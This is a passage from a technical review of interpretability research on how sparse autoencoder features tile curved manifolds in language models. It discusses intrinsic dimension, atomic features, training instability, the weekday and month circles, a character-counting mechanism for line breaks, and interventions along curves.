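d̂ = 1 / (average of log(rₖ/rⱼ) over all points and over j = 1, …, k−1)

An average of 1 indicates a curve, and 0.5 indicates a surface. The points must be dense enough for the manifold to look flat between neighbours. In high dimensions, a small sample tends to make the estimated dimension too low.

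In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the estimator, with ten neighbours, to the decoder directions of features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan". In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 such features were in the first layer. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.103, against 0.022 for the other features, and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 60, against 118. In Gemma 2 2B, the estimated dimension was 107 for single-word features and 180 for the others in the first layer, 36 and 499 in a middle layer, and 42 and 512 in the last.

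By these estimates, single-token features occupy a lower-dimensional region than other features, but 36 dimensions is still far more than the one dimension of a curve. Sample size may account for part of the gap, because most layers of Gemma 2 2B have only 80 to 160 single-token features out of 16,384. The estimate of 31 for the last layer of GPT-2 is especially doubtful, because Cho and colleagues counted no single-token features in that layer.

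Cho and colleagues give dimension estimates for only these two models, with one SAE family each, so the estimates cannot show whether the SAE family affects dimension. They found a clearer difference in how common single-token features were. These made up 0.14% of the features in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but were almost absent from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama models. Part of this difference comes from the detection method, which relied on activation values that a conversion step in Llama Scope had altered. For their causal tests, Cho and colleagues therefore selected features by how closely the decoder direction matched a single token's embedding.

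These tests subtracted a feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing comparable features did. In early layers the removal mainly disturbed the layers that followed, while in late layers it changed the output directly.

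Most effects were small. Content nouns accounted for about half of the features, and removing one lowered the logit by 0.06 on average. Only 13% of them changed it by more than 0.1. The features are necessary in the sense that removing them has a detectable effect, but the model usually works without them.

The results also varied by SAE family. With Llama Scope, the token's rank in the same layer's readout stayed within twice its earlier value after 96% to 98% of removals, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. The language models also differed in this comparison, but two SAE families gave different results even on the same Gemma models. A direction's closeness to a token's embedding therefore does not determine how much the model depends on that direction.

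### Groups that span a triangle

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for groups of directions that lie in one low-dimensional flat subspace, whatever the angles between them. A search based on cosine similarity instead finds directions that point roughly the same way. Levinson was looking for simplices. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points, so with three corners it is a triangle. Small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states represent their uncertainty this way. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and a point's weights on the corners, called its barycentric coordinates, give the probabilities of the states.

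Levinson applied k-subspace clustering, which groups vectors around flat subspaces instead of central points, to the 16,384 decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each cluster, a second network fitted a simplex to the part of the activations that the cluster's features contributed. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 features each, looked like simplices with three or four corners. In an earlier trial on a small transformer with five known hidden processes, the method found all five, and its clusters explained an average of 61% of the variance in the true probabilities.

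A simplex can also fit well when each feature covers its own region and the best single feature already contains all the useful information. To rule this out, Levinson required the barycentric coordinates to predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test: one only on activations near the corners, two only on activations in the interior, and two on both. Of the random clusters Levinson used as a control, three met the geometric criteria, but none passed the prediction test.

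Only three random clusters served as controls. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to their geometry, all three random ones would still fail about 29% of the time. The random clusters were also mostly larger than the real ones, with 17, 47 and 51 features. Passing the test does not establish that a cluster represents a simplex, because coordinates that combine several features can beat a single feature for other reasons. Levinson acknowledges this for the cluster with the strongest result, whose 26 features may mix several overlapping distinctions.

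Steering separated the clusters less well. Only one cluster that had passed a prediction test also scored higher than every random cluster (0.42, against a maximum of 0.36). Its six features seem to concern grammatical person. But its coordinates had no advantage in the interior of the triangle, and the language model that judged the outputs could not recognise one of the three corners even in unsteered text. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary.

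### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume the opposite, that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly right. Under this assumption, they prove that the set of directions that make up the activations, which they call atoms, is essentially unique. A smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some activations.

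Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too narrow to hold all the atoms. Let pᵢ be the frequency of atom i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. An SAE with m features and a suitable limit on active features recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. Since T(m) shrinks as m grows, a wider dictionary should keep the atoms that a narrower one found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary width. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

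The proof also assumes that the strengths of the active atoms vary freely. A circle of fixed radius violates this assumption, because a single angle determines the strengths of all the features that represent the circle. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for features that cover such a curve.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting and absorption, both observed earlier, seem to contradict the recovery principle. In feature splitting, more specific features replace a general one, as when separate features for commas and periods replace a punctuation feature. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to cases that a specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that begin with "a" may not respond to those that begin with "ab".

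Peng and colleagues explain both as a temporary stage. Suppose that a model represents a cat as pet + cat and a dog as pet + dog, where pet, cat and dog are perpendicular directions of length one. If an SAE has only one feature for this family, it learns a mixture dominated by pet, which is active for both animals. With two features, it does best by learning one for pet + cat and one for pet + dog. No feature then responds to pets in general, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With three features, the SAE can learn pet, cat and dog separately, so it again has a general pet feature. This requires two active features per animal instead of one, so a tight limit on active features can also prevent it.

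Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs trained on Google's text-embedding model gemini-embedding-2. With 512 features, the best feature for words that begin with "a" responded to at least 88% of the words in each of four subgroups. With 2,048 features, the best one responded to every word that begins with "ah" but to only 24% of those that begin with "ab". With 131,072 features, the best one responded to at least 93% of the words in every subgroup. However, the wider SAEs also had more active features, and the dip at 2,048 features disappeared when the narrow SAEs were given as many active features as the wider ones. Much of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from too strict a limit on active features.

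Templeton and colleagues found that features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, lay near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Peng and colleagues suggest the same explanation here, that these directions are mixtures that share a component for the region. If so, the similarity should fade when the SAE has enough features and can use enough of them at once. This happened with their features for words that begin with "a", whose median cosine similarity was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.01 in one with 131,072.

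Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 features on the Gemini model and on a second embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while sets of principal components shared at most 15%. Single features identified prefixes, places and biological groups best at the two largest widths, whether the categories were general or specific.

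A match in these tests meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. This threshold is too loose to exclude splitting. In the pet example, pet + cat has a similarity of 0.71 with the pure pet direction, so it would count as the same feature. Matching features by activation mostly resolves this problem, since 60% and 66% of the features at width 4,096 also had counterparts with closely correlated activations in every larger SAE. A more important limitation is that both models produce one vector per text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of a language model next.

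### Instability between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's features depend on its random initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the initial weights than ReLU SAEs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

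Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds can explain this. Many different tilings represent the same curve equally well, and each training run may produce a different one. For instance, the three directions in the worked example still rebuild the circle perfectly if all three are turned by 60 degrees, but no new direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with an old one. At the usual threshold of 0.7, an SAE with the old directions and an SAE with the new ones would share none of these features, although both represent the same circle.

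The explanation works less well when more features tile a circle. With four evenly spaced directions, every old direction is within 45 degrees of a new one no matter how far the set rotates, so all four would pass the threshold. A circle tiled by many features would therefore look stable. The manifold explanation works only if each curve has few features or the manifold extends through more dimensions.

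In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of individual features by training 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in initialization, on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features either recurred in almost every run or, less often, in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

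The unstable features did not recur individually across runs, but the subspace they spanned did. One would expect this if each run learned different axes for the same region, as on a manifold. However, that subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions fill, was roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%). The automatic descriptions of unstable features also tended to mention word fragments, capital letters and punctuation rather than the ordered concepts that researchers usually find on curves.

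The theory of atomic features offers another explanation for the instability. An SAE cannot recover rare atoms, so different runs may mix them differently. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, two runs shared 92% of their directions at 512 features, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768, and in the wider SAEs the more frequent features were more likely to appear in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, so the stable features can account for most of the reconstruction. Manifolds may still cause some of the instability, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

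### Observations that would separate the two readings

Peng and colleagues accept that curves exist. They selected 12 month-related features from their widest Gemini SAE and looked at how strongly each was active on the 366 dates of the year. These activations alone reproduced a curved arrangement of the dates. They interpret the months as atoms whose overlapping activations produce the curve. Bhalla and colleagues could describe the same 12 features as tiles on a manifold, so the result fits both interpretations.

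The angles between neighbouring features would be more informative. If a concept consists of atoms, the features for related values should become nearly perpendicular as the dictionary widens and the limit on active features loosens. If the features are instead spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours should become more alike as their number grows, with a cosine similarity of 0 for four features, 0.71 for eight and 0.97 for 24. The features for words that begin with "a" became closer to perpendicular, but first letters and prefixes form a hierarchy rather than a curve. Measuring the angles for hue, temperature or years would be a fairer test.

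Such concepts also have few natural boundaries, so tiles could divide the range of hues at different places in each training run, whereas atoms should divide it at the same places every time. Widening the dictionary would also help to tell atoms from tiles. A broad feature that is an atom should remain when narrower ones appear beside it, provided enough features can be active at once, but a tile should be replaced by narrower features, as happened in the toy circles of Michaud and colleagues. These comparisons would need a stricter cosine similarity threshold than 0.7, because at that level two features 45 degrees apart still count as a match.

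### Features of one manifold can point anywhere

Similar decoder directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for features to belong to the same manifold. Two perpendicular features can span the plane of a circle, and features that tile opposite sides of a circle centred on the origin have a cosine similarity of −1. A search for similar directions would separate these features, and it might group features for San Francisco landmarks that share a component but don't form a curve. Bhalla and colleagues report that correlated directions may not be enough to find manifolds. Testing whether having many close neighbours in decoder space predicts how a feature steers requires interventions.

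Levinson's clustering by subspace avoids the dependence on angles but cannot identify the smallest groups. Any two directions that are not parallel span a plane, so the weights of a pair that captures a circle can look exactly like those of an unrelated pair. The two pairs then differ only in their activations on text where the concept varies.

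## Manifolds found by watching features and activations on text

Most reported manifolds come from running a model on text and recording its activations, or the features that respond. These recordings contain information that the decoder directions lack. A researcher still has to find the features that belong together among tens of thousands, and then check that the shape they form is more than a few unrelated directions plotted together.

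### Circles from clusters of features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched two language models for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They began with the decoder directions. A sparsity penalty, they argue, pushes an SAE to cover a circle with many features instead of two, and neighbouring features on the circle then point in similar directions. A chain of similar neighbours connects even features on opposite sides. Their method has three steps:

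1. Cluster the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Run the SAE on many activations with every feature outside one cluster switched off, and discard the activations on which no feature in the cluster is active.
3. Plot the principal components of the partial reconstructions.

For GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. Three clusters contained clear circles, one showing the days of the week in order, one the months and one the years of the twentieth century. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This produced roughly 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 and again found weekdays and months, but no other obvious case.

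A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so this procedure needs at least six evenly spaced features to find a flat circle. If an SAE covers the circle with only three or four, neighboring features are not linked and the circle does not appear as one cluster. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few shapes. Their clustering may be too weak, many manifolds may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many to find.

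The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the concept is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. The days form seven separate clumps, with little between them in ordinary text. In Mistral, however, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. To test whether the gaps are meaningful, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations moved towards Sunday for the early phrases and towards Tuesday for the late ones, as expected if position on the circle represents time.

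### Two tests of irreducibility

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional plot can't establish that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional object reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b in either of two ways. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Their example is latitude and longitude, which often occur together but which they treat as independent. The object is a mixture if it combines cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is a representation of dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction.

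Real activations satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how nearly each one holds. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line, meaning within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible object should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

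Three tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a triangle have a mixture index of 2/3, because a line can pass through two of them. Seven such clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon have an index of 2/7.

Engels and colleagues averaged both indices over four planes for each GPT-2 cluster, then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They ranked 8th, 105th and 12th when the indices were combined another way. The known circles therefore rank quite high, but some clusters with no clear interpretation rank even higher.

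The tests also share a weakness with the plots, since both look at one plane at a time. If a model gives each day of the week an unrelated direction, the seven days sit at the corners of a six-dimensional simplex. This is a mixture by definition, because a flat slice can pass through six corners and miss the seventh. But when projected onto a suitable plane, the corners form a regular heptagon and get a good score.

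The order of the days is better evidence. There are 360 ways to arrange seven items around a ring, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and only one is the calendar order. For twelve months, there are about 20 million. Chance is not a plausible explanation, even after a search through thousands of clusters.

A model can have a clear circle without being able to calculate with it. On questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. Interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that the two larger models use their circles for this task.

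### A curve that counts characters

The most complete account of how a model uses a manifold concerns line breaks. Lines in source code, emails and scanned documents often break at a fixed width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. It receives only tokens, without their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

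In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the correct prediction is a line break. To predict this, the model must combine the number of characters so far in the line, the line width implied by earlier lines, and the length of a word it has not yet written. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

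They first looked at a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with a dictionary of ten million features. Ten of these features tracked the character count. For instance, one responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. A feature's response curve, or tuning curve, plots its activation against the value of a concept. The ten features had smooth, hill-shaped curves that were wider at higher counts, and two or three features were active at a time.

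Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting curve through the six dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore one and its ambient dimension about six. A reconstruction from the ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. This form of tiling uses fewer features than dilution, which at its usual ratio would take about 60 here.

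Linear regression alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicted the character count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but such a good fit doesn't show that the count is represented along a single direction. Even when a curve bends strongly, a weighted sum of its coordinates can rise almost steadily along it.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curvature as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable. If 150 counts lay along one ray, either the highest counts would need enormous vectors or neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of nearly constant length. The drawback is what they call ringing, in which the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have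 negative cosine similarities, and those further still have positive ones again. The ripples in the circle of months have the same mathematical origin, because both representations keep only the first few waves.

### How attention heads compare the count with the line width

An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes how much each earlier token contributes by multiplying the current activation by one matrix (the query matrix) and the earlier activation by another (the key matrix), then taking the dot product of the results. In this task, the activation at the current token represents the character count, and the activations at earlier newline tokens represent the line width, both as positions along curves.

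A simplified version on a flat circle shows how a head can compare them. Let a count of i have the angle iδ and a line width of k the angle kδ, for some small angle δ. If the head's matrices turn the count forward by εδ, the dot product is proportional to

cos((k − i − ε)δ)

Over a range shorter than a full turn, this is largest when exactly ε characters remain (k − i = ε), whatever the line width. A representation along one direction would not allow this, because linear maps could only rescale the count and the width, and their product would grow steadily with both.

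Gurnee and colleagues found heads that worked this way. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaked at about 0.25, where the count equaled the width. After multiplication by the matrices of one of these "boundary heads", the similarity peaked at almost 1, at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

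One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is about the same for 5 as for 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and each head's output varies most where the outputs of others are flat. The sum of these outputs traces a curve, and two principal components account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations classified real cases with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

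The model also uses several heads to compute the count itself. Each important head in the first layer adds a vector that moves almost along a straight line as the count changes, and the curve appears only when these vectors are added up. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last newline by the average token length, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

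### Tests of the counting mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Setting the count subspace to zero in one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. In a finer test on the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing the six-dimensional part alone was enough to alter the prediction of a line break, as was replacing the estimate of characters remaining.

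They also predicted a case in which the newline prediction would fail. In files that list changes to code, "@@" marks a place from which counting might restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the attention of these heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested reduced the newline's probability only moderately. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly related to code or used as delimiters, and many of the disruptive strings also changed where the heads attended.

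This is much stronger evidence than a plot because it shows that the model uses the subspace. It cannot show whether points off the curve would work less well, because replacing one average with another only moves the activation between two points on the curve. The study also covers only one model and a task that the model performs very well, with a variable that researchers can compute for every token.

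The features were useful mainly as a starting point. Gurnee and colleagues had begun without them and made little progress, because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The features showed that count and width were separate quantities, and where in the text the model represented each. But each feature's role was not clear from the examples on which it was active, and the differences between features appeared only on synthetic text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also finds hill-shaped response curves, and reports that automatically generated labels often miss a feature's role in counting.

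Dictionaries of three sizes gave count features with very similar ranges. This is evidence against the worry that a wider dictionary will divide a curve ever more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count must be near zero, fixes the position of the first feature and therefore of the others. A closed circle has no such starting point, so the result may not carry over to weekdays or hues. Gurnee and colleagues did see some splitting by line width, with several features that covered the same counts but activated more strongly on longer or shorter lines.

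### Response curves in Llama 3.1 8B

A curve represented by ten features may be an unusually simple case. Bhalla and colleagues examined nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, where an activation has 4,096 numbers. For most concepts, they filled a sentence template with different values, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation at the last token. In principal component plots, weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl with hue running around it. Temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias varied along a single scale.

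They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text: the standard ReLU version, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the activations. To look for capture, Bhalla and colleagues applied the score from their synthetic experiments, the restricted R²:

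R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m is a point on the manifold, m̂ its reconstruction from a few selected features alone, m̄ the average point, and the sums run over all points. Under capture, the score should approach 1 once the number of features equals the ambient dimension. In Llama it kept rising well past that number before it levelled off, which places these SAEs in the dilution regime. The published curve is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so a few concepts may come closer to capture than the average suggests.

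Response curves show where on a manifold each feature is active. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire describes a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end and another for extreme heat that is active at the other. The weekday features each respond mainly to one day, but how they divide the space around the manifold depends on the type of SAE. TopK features divide it by angle, while standard SAE features divide it with straight cuts.

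To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so become active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Together these features represent a year as a combination of two parts, whereas the count features divide a line of text into consecutive stretches. If the activations were the sum of a decade part and a last-digit part, the representation would be separable by the definition of Engels and colleagues, because the last digit is almost independent of the decade in a list of consecutive years. A helix in a plot may therefore come from two simpler objects added together. Nobody appears to have applied the separability test to this case, although it would be easy.

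### Grouping features with an Ising model

A researcher who does not know the concept in advance needs some way to group the features that cover it. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. It ignores how strongly each feature is active. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

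p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + sum over features of hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. After controlling for all the other features, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states.

Take three features, A, B and C, with every h at zero and the same coupling J for each pair. There are eight possible patterns. In two of them all three features agree, so the products add up to 3. In the other six, one feature differs from the other two, and the products add up to −1. The probability that all three agree is then

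2e^(3J) / (2e^(3J) + 6e^(−J))

With J = 0 this is 25%, the same as for three coin tosses. It rises to 71% with J = 0.5 and falls to 4% with J = −0.5.

Capture gives positive couplings, because the same small group of features is active at every point on the manifold and inactive elsewhere. Shattering gives negative couplings, because a feature for one stretch of the manifold is active only where the others are not. Dilution gives both. Suppose feature A responds to cold and mild temperatures, B to all but the extremes, and C to mild and hot temperatures, and that A and C overlap so little that they are rarely active together. B then has positive couplings with A and C, while the coupling between A and C is negative. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by the average sign of its couplings, which is +1 under pure capture, −1 under pure shattering and 1/3 in this example.

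A coupling, unlike a correlation, leaves out indirect links. Suppose A and B have a coupling of 1, B and C have a coupling of 1, and A and C have a coupling of 0. A and C still have a correlation of 0.58, entirely through B. This matters for text, where two features may be active together only because both accompany a third.

Negative couplings between rare features are hard to detect. If two independent features are each active on one token in a thousand, both should be active on about one token in a million. Finding no such token in a million is weak evidence that the features exclude each other, while finding a hundred would be overwhelming evidence of a positive link. General text will therefore reveal a group of features that are active together much sooner than a shattered manifold of equally rare features.

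### Comparing the grouping measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between features: the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the correlation of activation values, pointwise mutual information (how often two features are active together, compared with how often chance predicts), the Ising coupling, and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active when another is). For each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), they used labelled examples to choose the top three features. A good measure should give high values for features in the same group and low values for features in different groups.

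Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to separate them. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' view that features belong to the same manifold because of when they are active, not because of their directions.

The test is small, with nine features and 36 pairs, only nine of which lie within a manifold. Its results give no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is far simpler. Decoder cosine failed in this test, but Engels and colleagues used it to find weekdays and months in two other models. Their method can link distant features through intermediate ones, most of which this test leaves out because it compares only three selected features per manifold.

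To search without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fitted the Ising model to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features and an average of 64 active per token. They grouped features with strong positive or negative couplings, and kept the groups whose activations varied mainly in a few dimensions. This recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one they had not looked for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing and varies with the degree of measurement error and imprecision. They regard these manifolds as hypotheses, and describe grouping after training as a workaround until a better kind of dictionary exists. Features that serve several concepts make the groups less distinct. Grouping can also mistakenly merge concepts that often occur together, as the synthetic tests showed.

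### Templates and chosen concepts

A template holds the rest of the sentence fixed, so the first principal components mostly reflect the chosen concept. In ordinary text, many other things vary too, and the concept may not dominate those components. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gives an example from the same Llama model, with truth instead of an ordered concept. For statements about cities built from a template, the first two principal components separated true from false almost perfectly by layer 14. For more varied claims, the two groups overlapped at every layer.

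This objection applies to the template plots of Bhalla and colleagues, but hardly to the circles found by Engels and colleagues, who did not choose weekdays in advance. Their search of about 2,500 clusters in two models found five circles, for three concepts, which gives a rough idea of how rare such clear cases are. The method would miss many manifolds, so this count is not an estimate of how many exist, but it gives little support to the claim that curved structure is everywhere. Weekdays, months, hue and temperature are popular examples partly because people already know what order to look for.

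### Misleading projections

Principal components show the directions of greatest variance, whatever causes it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) plotted prompts with four labels at four depths in a model. The first two components accounted for between 52% and 94% of the variance, but the labels never formed four stable clusters, and at one depth the plot mainly showed differences in distance from the centre. A classifier could still recover the model's own yes-or-no judgments with a balanced accuracy of up to 92%. A plot can therefore capture most of the variance and still fail to show information about a concept that is present.

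Engels and colleagues ran into the second problem in Mistral. When the model added a number of days to a weekday, the top components of its activations at the final token showed no circle for the answer. A clear circle appeared at layer 25 after they subtracted everything a linear regression could predict from the starting day and the number of days separately.

### Null models

A null model is a version of the data with the structure in question removed and other properties left intact. If the null data produce an equally good curve, the original curve is not evidence of that structure. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of genes and cells, and found that the choice of null was one of the decisions that mattered most. Its strictest check compared each result with the highest of the 95th percentiles from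 several nulls. The same statistical problem applies to language models, though biological models may differ from them.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used different nulls for different measures. To test whether a classifier could read a label from the activations, it shuffled the labels. To test whether directions were consistent across conditions, it shuffled the coordinates separately within each condition. This keeps the statistics of the individual coordinates but destroys any shared direction.

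Shuffling the labels is too easy a test for a curve, because any model that gives similar vectors to neighbouring months will pass it. The theory of co-occurrence showed that a circle with ripples appears if similarity depends only on the interval between two months. A harder null would therefore keep this pattern of similarity and remove everything else. Prieto and colleagues got a circle of months without a neural network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, and applied principal component analysis directly to the twelve columns for the months.

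A circle in a language model's activations is real structure, even if it only reflects the statistics of text, but it doesn't by itself show that the model calculates with angles. The study of line breaks used a random subspace and a random head as controls for that further claim, so its evidence is stronger than a plot's.

### Reconstruction and the meaning of single features

Finding a known curve in an SAE's output is also weak evidence about its features, since any reconstruction must reproduce the curve if its error is small compared with the manifold. With a larger error, the curve may be lost. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance could completely miss a concept that accounts for 1% of it.

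The same caution applies when different SAEs agree. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly across their SAEs, but patterns of feature activity on the points of a given manifold matched well. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry but not the individual features. However, some of that agreement is expected because all the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the same activations. The plots by Engels and colleagues are a stricter test because each uses only the features of one cluster.

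## Interventions along curves compared with straight lines

Researchers test whether a model uses a curve in its activations by moving an activation from one point on the curve to another and observing the output. The earliest experiments swapped one day or month for another. More recent ones track the output as the activation moves along a whole path, and compare a path along the curve with a straight line between the same two points.

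### Swapping days and months

Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. At the token for the starting day, they took the top five principal components of the activations and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with seven evenly spaced points. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane of the circle. They also replaced the part of the activation outside that plane with its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from other directions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about Thursday. The evidence was strongest for days of the week. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting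 day to the final token.

The experiments in Mistral also included points that no day occupies, at distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the circle's radius. The results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

In one version of the experiment, Engels and colleagues used the plane from their cluster of weekday features in an SAE at layer 8 of Mistral, and measured how far the intervention moved the logits from the original answer towards the new one. The average shift was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations. When they used each plane at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave a shift of 2.32 and the directly fitted one had almost no effect. The SAE had therefore found a plane that the model uses, but a whole cluster of features was needed to span it, and labelled examples were needed to place the days within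 it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran a similar intervention on numbers, which they describe as points on a helix. The helix combines a line, which represents a number's size, with a circle, which represents its remainder after division by some period. With a period of ten, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one position on the circle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about weekdays and months by ordinary addition, rather than by moving around the circle that represents them. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts the sum to February. Feucht and colleagues located a small subspace at layer 18 that contains the sum, and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from an addition into a question about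 months produced the matching month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. Copying from questions about months into additions produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The circle is present throughout at the token for the starting month, but at the final token it does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

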